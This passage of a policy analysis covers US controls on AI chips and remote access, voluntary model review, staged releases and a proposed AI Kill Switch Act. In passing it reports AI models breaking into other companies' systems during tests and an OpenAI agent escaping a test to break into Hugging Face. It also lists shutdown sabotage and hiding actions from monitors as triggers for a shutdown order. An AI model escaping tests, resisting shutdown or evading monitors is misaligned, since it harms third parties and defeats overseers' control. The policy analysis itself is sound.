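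The requirement applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster. An operator also can't avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made machine. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of US content, but BIS disallowed that exemption here.

This approach does not work inside the United States. Renting out a chip in Virginia involves neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country, so the Shenzhen company could rent it without a license under section 744.24. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The remote access bill would let Commerce restrict the rental in Virginia too.

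#### Whose headquarters?

The license requirement depends on whether the customer, or its ultimate parent company, is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The citizenship of the customer's staff does not matter. A Shenzhen company's subsidiaries in Singapore and Delaware are both covered. The remote access bill is weaker here, because a Delaware subsidiary is not a foreign person.

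BIS used a more precise description than "Chinese-owned." A company headquartered in Singapore is not covered merely because a Chinese investor holds a 30 percent stake. But BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed places, so they still have to ask about the investor.

### How many chips the threshold allows

BIS set the threshold for significant computing power at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

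The number is lower for faster chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

These figures come from the manufacturers' published speeds. They are consistent with a January 2026 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips with a TPP below 21,000.

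An operator has to add up the computing power it provides across "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Irish operator rents the Shenzhen company 400 H100s in Dublin and another 400 in Cork, and the two sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the operator needs a license, which it may not need if the sites are separate. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves covered customers from the rest.

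The threshold is low compared with what the most advanced training requires. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which Heim and Egan wanted identity checks to begin. The rule therefore covers many companies that are nowhere near training a leading model.

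It also covers companies that only run models. BIS wrote that it wanted to restrict computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced AI. For inference, 760 chips is a lot. In the earlier distillation example, which used invented figures for the length of each answer and the computation it required, producing 151 million answers took 3 × 10^24 operations. The 760 chips could do that in about four months.

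### Selling answers from a foreign data center

Renting chips to the Shenzhen company is clearly covered. Selling it a model's answers is a harder case, because the company never controls the chips and can't choose which program they run.

Suppose a Singapore company runs an open-weight model on 5,000 H100s in Dublin and sells access through an API. One customer is a logistics firm in Jakarta whose parent is in Shenzhen. BIS's wording seems broad enough to cover the sale. The rule applies to "direct or indirect access" to computing power and to power provided "to or for" a covered company, and chips answering the logistics firm's prompts are arguably providing power for it. The rule also refers to running models, which suggests that BIS had inference in mind.

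The Singapore company could reply that it sells text, and that its customer has access to a model, not to computing power. BIS has treated using software on a server as different from renting the server. But BIS is unlikely to accept this argument, because it would let a cloud company avoid the rule by putting a model between its customer and the chips.

The harder question is how much computing power the customer receives. AI providers usually spread requests over a shared pool of chips, and one chip may work on several customers' prompts at once. If the logistics firm uses 2 percent of the pool, its share equals 100 H100s, or about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold. If BIS instead counts the whole pool that might handle the firm's prompts, the total is 79 million TPP, and the provider needs a license for a single small account.

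Counting the customer's share is the more sensible reading. On the other reading, the threshold would have almost no effect on shared services, since any large provider would exceed it with its first Chinese-headquartered customer. But providers would still need to know whether to measure the customer's peak or average share, and whether to combine the shares of several covered customers. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for companies to raise in their comments, which are due January 19, 2027.

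On the likelier reading, selling answers from abroad to a company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiary, is covered only in large volumes. In this example, covered customers would have to use about 15 percent of the pool. A cautious provider might turn them all away rather than measure their use.

### Regulating by volume and headquarters

To apply the rule, the Irish operator has to know where its large customers and their parent companies are headquartered, and how much computing power it gives them. It can put both in the contract and check them when the contract changes. It does not have to read prompts, decide whether an answer contains turbine know-how, or find out which employee typed the question.

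The license requirement also doesn't depend on who reads the answers. If a Chinese AI company rents 1,000 H100s in Dublin to answer questions from users in Brazil, the operator needs a license because the computing power goes to the Chinese company. No one needs a license when a Chinese citizen in Dublin uses a model through an Irish employer.

Licensing based on the number of chips rented is much cheaper than checking queries, but much less precise. A Chinese drug company with a harmless research project needs a license for 1,000 chips, while a Chinese hacking group could rent 100 without one. As with identity checks, a company could also split its work between unrelated operators or hide behind a shell company.

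BIS made one exception based on what the computing power is for. It does not require a license for "commercial recommender systems," such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat. To use the exception, an operator has to know what its customer is running, and may have to rely on what the customer says. A retailer could, for example, use its rented chips for recommendations during the day and train a language model on them at night.

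Combined with the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the new control produces some strange differences:

| How the Shenzhen company gets computing power | License needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships it H200s in China | Yes | Case by case, if certain conditions are met |
| A supplier ships it H200s in Dublin | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| It rents 1,000 H200s in Dublin | Yes, since November 2026 | Case by case |
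| It rents 700 H200s in Dublin | Not under section 744.24 | Not applicable |
| It rents 1,000 H200s in Virginia | Not under section 744.24 | Not applicable |

Under the rules as written, the company has a better chance of getting H200s in China, where the US government could do little to supervise them, than in its own data center in Ireland. The rules also favor American cloud companies, because a Chinese customer can rent their servers in the United States without the license it would need in Ireland.

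### Existing customers and past deployments

Foreign data centers that already had large Chinese customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, so an operator that waits until January to apply may not get an answer in time.

Data centers that continue service without a license "face future export restrictions." BIS may have chosen this threat because continuing an existing service involves no new shipment and perhaps no new transfer. BIS can still cut off an operator's supply of chips, which matters a lot to any data center that plans to expand.

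BIS also commented on the legality of past deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions "significant but contestable." Much may depend on whether chips that an Irish company owned but had set aside for a Chinese tenant were "destined for" the tenant under the older rule.

Operators can point to BIS's cloud opinions, and Wiley agrees that export controls did not bar data centers from providing this kind of remote access before November. Operators can also cite BIS's May 2026 guidance. According to Crowell's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS confirmed that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a license anywhere in the world but treated "bona fide data center operators" separately. BIS could reply that a company set up to hold chips for a single Chinese tenant is not a bona fide operator.

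The 90-day period helps the operators' case a little, since it would be odd to give people three months to license something that was already illegal. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the shipment, which would be $120 million for 2,000 chips at a hypothetical $30,000 each.

### Model weights and five more countries

The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights. BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology. Without that jurisdiction, section 744.24 would apply to fewer foreign data centers.

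With 4E091 gone, an American laboratory can put a closed model's weights on a server in Dublin without a license under that entry, although end-use controls and restrictions on particular recipients still apply. The new rule controls the chips that run a model but does not replace the control on the model itself.

BIS also now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it considers the risk of diversion from those countries unusually high. Stan notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

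Malaysia has the most obvious reason to worry. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, and that analysts warned closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. A Malaysian operator now needs a license to import the chips even if all its customers are Malaysian, while an Irish operator with no large Chinese customers does not.

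## Other ways to direct a provider: staged release, voluntary review and shutdown orders

The government can also influence how a company runs its model without claiming that anyone has exported anything. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, and in September it agreed on safety terms with six companies. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would let officials order a shutdown. None of these measures depends on what a single answer contains or on an engineer's citizenship.

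### Thirty days of voluntary review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary review process. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

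A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Those partners get the model after the government's access period, so ordinary customers could wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

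The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." But it also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so Commerce could impose a license requirement on Anthropic under export law without contradicting the order. A company also could not have sued over the disclaimer, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

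The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not released the text in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The tests themselves should arguably stay secret, because a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers, but the reasons for keeping the procedure secret are less clear. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure, while accepting that it might withhold some portions. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest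 companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the big companies had already read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out.

A voluntary process also misses any developer that declines to join. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the order's possible gaps, along with too narrow a definition of covered models and a review too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

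### The staged release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before the framework existed, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Neither office issues export licenses. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

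OpenAI described this as a request, and nobody appears to have cited a law requiring it to agree. Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI did not place the model in its own most dangerous category. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the strongest version found bugs and the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

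The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. It isn't entirely clear who chose them. OpenAI's announcement says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government." But according to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Feedback differs little from approval if OpenAI would not add a customer whom officials disliked.

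OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after more testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The limits had lasted 13 days. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted." That may be legally correct, but the review evidently had some effect on the product. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after its discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

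This disrupted customers much less than the June order did, because nobody lost a tool they were already using and OpenAI's older models stayed available. The Canadian engineer in Boston could have used GPT-5.6 if her employer was one of the partners. OpenAI still objected to making the process permanent, because it keeps the best tools from businesses, people who defend computer systems, and partners abroad.

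### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made its commitments after the government had taken its models off the market. Spencer Fane lists three from Lutnick's June 30 letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic published a more detailed version the same day. It promised to:

- give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them
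- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and let them test the fixes
- share its reports on how people misuse its models before publishing them
- set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- work toward a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was already in place. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and the Congressional Research Service notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to give a Commerce agency access to major new models. The consequence of falling short was new, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if he judged that Anthropic had broken its commitments.

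Anthropic would find it hard to know in advance what counts as a breach, because a promise to address security risks could mean fixing every jailbreak or only the serious ones. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that the letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal before Commerce acts again. The letter also binds only Anthropic, although Anthropic asked for rules that apply equally to all developers of advanced models.

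### The September accord

The White House took a broader approach on September 29, when Trump and technology executives signed an accord on AI safety. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The companies promised to prevent their systems from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways," and to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

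Trump compared the accord to a constitution, but it is not legally binding, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

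| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

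The companies have promised to hire auditors by a set date but have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The promises cover only the companies that signed, and Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell access to advanced models, have not signed.

The accord also addresses a different problem from the June order. An auditor might discover that a model breaks into computers without being asked, but that finding would reveal little about whether a foreign military could get hold of the model, which was Lutnick's stated concern. The accord could replace part of what officials wanted from Anthropic, such as better internal controls, but not restrictions on who can use a model.

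### Can a company refuse?

Whether any of these arrangements is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS could restrict their models if they did not follow the process in the executive order. Spencer Fane argues that orders backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework "coercive in practice." HSF Kramer similarly argues that the threat of sudden export controls makes it very risky for a company not to take part.

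OpenAI's case gives some support to this. Two weeks after Commerce shut down its main competitor's best models, OpenAI accepted limits it openly disliked. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the country has an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan, who quote him, also report critics' concern that officials could use such a system to favor some companies and that the others would have no legal recourse.

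But fear of export controls can't explain everything. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. Companies may also want a review because government testers might find a flaw before criminals do, and because a developer that has cooperated is in a better position if something goes wrong later.

HSF Kramer argues that negotiation may bring faster and better results than going to court. Anthropic got both models back within three weeks. No court had ruled on Legion's lawsuit by then, and a district court did not decide FedEx's 2019 suit until 2020. Anthropic could have asked for emergency relief, but it would have had to overcome ECRA's limits on judicial review, and it was losing customers every day.

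This is a good reason for a company to negotiate, but it does not show that the company was free to refuse. A company that settles because the courts are too slow is still acting under pressure. Negotiation may not be the only reason for the quick result. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal partly to industry criticism and to worries that foreign rivals would gain ground. Because Anthropic settled, the next company to receive such a letter still does not know whether the letter is lawful.

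### The AI Kill Switch Act

A statute granting a shutdown power would at least settle who can order a shutdown and when. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23. The day before, Altman acknowledged that an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

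Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
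- It hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is so broad that it might cover a model that ignores an instruction while doing maintenance on a power company's computers, even if it causes no damage. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring the order to be "proportionate" to the incident. The Secretary could order a company to suspend one account or one pattern of use, cut off all users, or shut the model down.

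The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The June order had no interagency review, so the consultation would add a small check. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress.

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security would update these definitions annually and would need to clarify the revenue test. If the test's phrase "such technology" means one particular model, the newest models would be exempt because they earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June on that reading.

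A company that defied an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Other violations, such as being unable to shut a model down, could carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. If the bill's higher penalty had applied to the June order and Anthropic had kept its models running for all 18 days, it would have risked a penalty of up to $360 million. Unlike export law, the bill has no criminal penalties of its own.

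A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. ECRA exempts most export decisions from the APA, but the bill doesn't exempt these orders, so the judges could probably ask whether the evidence supported the shutdown.

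The bill would probably not have authorized the June order, because it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and Amazon's researchers found their bypass by testing Fable. The exclusion may also cover the incident that prompted the bill. OpenAI's model was being tested when it escaped, although the government could argue that breaking into another company's systems was no longer part of the test.

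The government might also learn about an incident late, since companies would have 15 days to report one. A shutdown order works only on copies the company controls. A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee. Like the remote access bill, it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

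A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a higher threshold for intervention. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only if it posed an imminent risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing, and each order would have to state what the company must do to get it lifted, which is the kind of information Congress asked Lutnick for in June.

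The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict an advanced model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could try to avoid that restriction by saying its concern was diversion to a foreign military, as Lutnick did.

### A published technical threshold

BIS could also make its export rules more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once the government has identified the technical features that concern it, BIS could publish a control in the 0Y521 category so that every developer would know the threshold.

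The 0Y521 series is a temporary part of the control list for items that BIS wants to restrict before it settles on a permanent entry. The Y stands for the product group, so software goes in 0D521 and technology in 0E521. BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an item, and the entry normally expires after a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020, BIS used 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite and aerial images. The control took effect on publication and required a license for exports to every country except Canada.

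A threshold for AI models would be hard to write. Computing power is easy to measure, and BIS used it in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it only roughly predicts how well a model can hack. A score on a hacking test would be more relevant, but the NSA's tests are classified. Anthropic's proposed severity scale would not solve this, because it grades failures of safeguards rather than models.

The larger limitation is that an entry on the control list still covers only exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could use it to stop a company from sending a model's weights to Singapore or giving them to a foreign researcher in San Francisco. The entry would not settle whether a customer in Toronto receives an export when she types a prompt, and BIS would need something like the remote access bill for that.

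### Speed, review and equal treatment

The measures differ most in how quickly they work and in whether anyone can challenge them:

| Measure | Standard | Who can review the decision | How fast it works | Does it treat competitors alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under EO 14409 | Classified test of hacking ability | The order provides no appeal | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Only among developers that join |
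| GPT-5.6 staged release | None published | No formal review | Began at launch and lasted 13 days | No, the request went to one company |
| Anthropic's commitments | General promises, with undisclosed details | Commerce judges compliance, with no set appeal | Commerce can reimpose controls by letter | No |
| September accord | Each company's own control standards | Outside auditors and board committees | Months | Only among the six signatories |
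| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered incident | Homeland Security, then an appeals court | At once, even during an appeal | Yes, above the size thresholds |
| 0Y521 entry (suggested) | Published technical threshold | BIS, with very limited court review | On publication | Yes, above the threshold |

The bill would treat companies equally on paper, but it says that the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" act, so the Secretary could order a shutdown at one company and overlook a similar incident at another. A court could at least ask for an explanation, whereas nobody could demand one when the government approved the companies in OpenAI's preview.

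Size thresholds also exclude some competitors by design. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could run a model as capable as OpenAI's without being subject to the Kill Switch Act. A directive to American companies has little effect on developers in China. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same software flaws that led Commerce to act against Fable.
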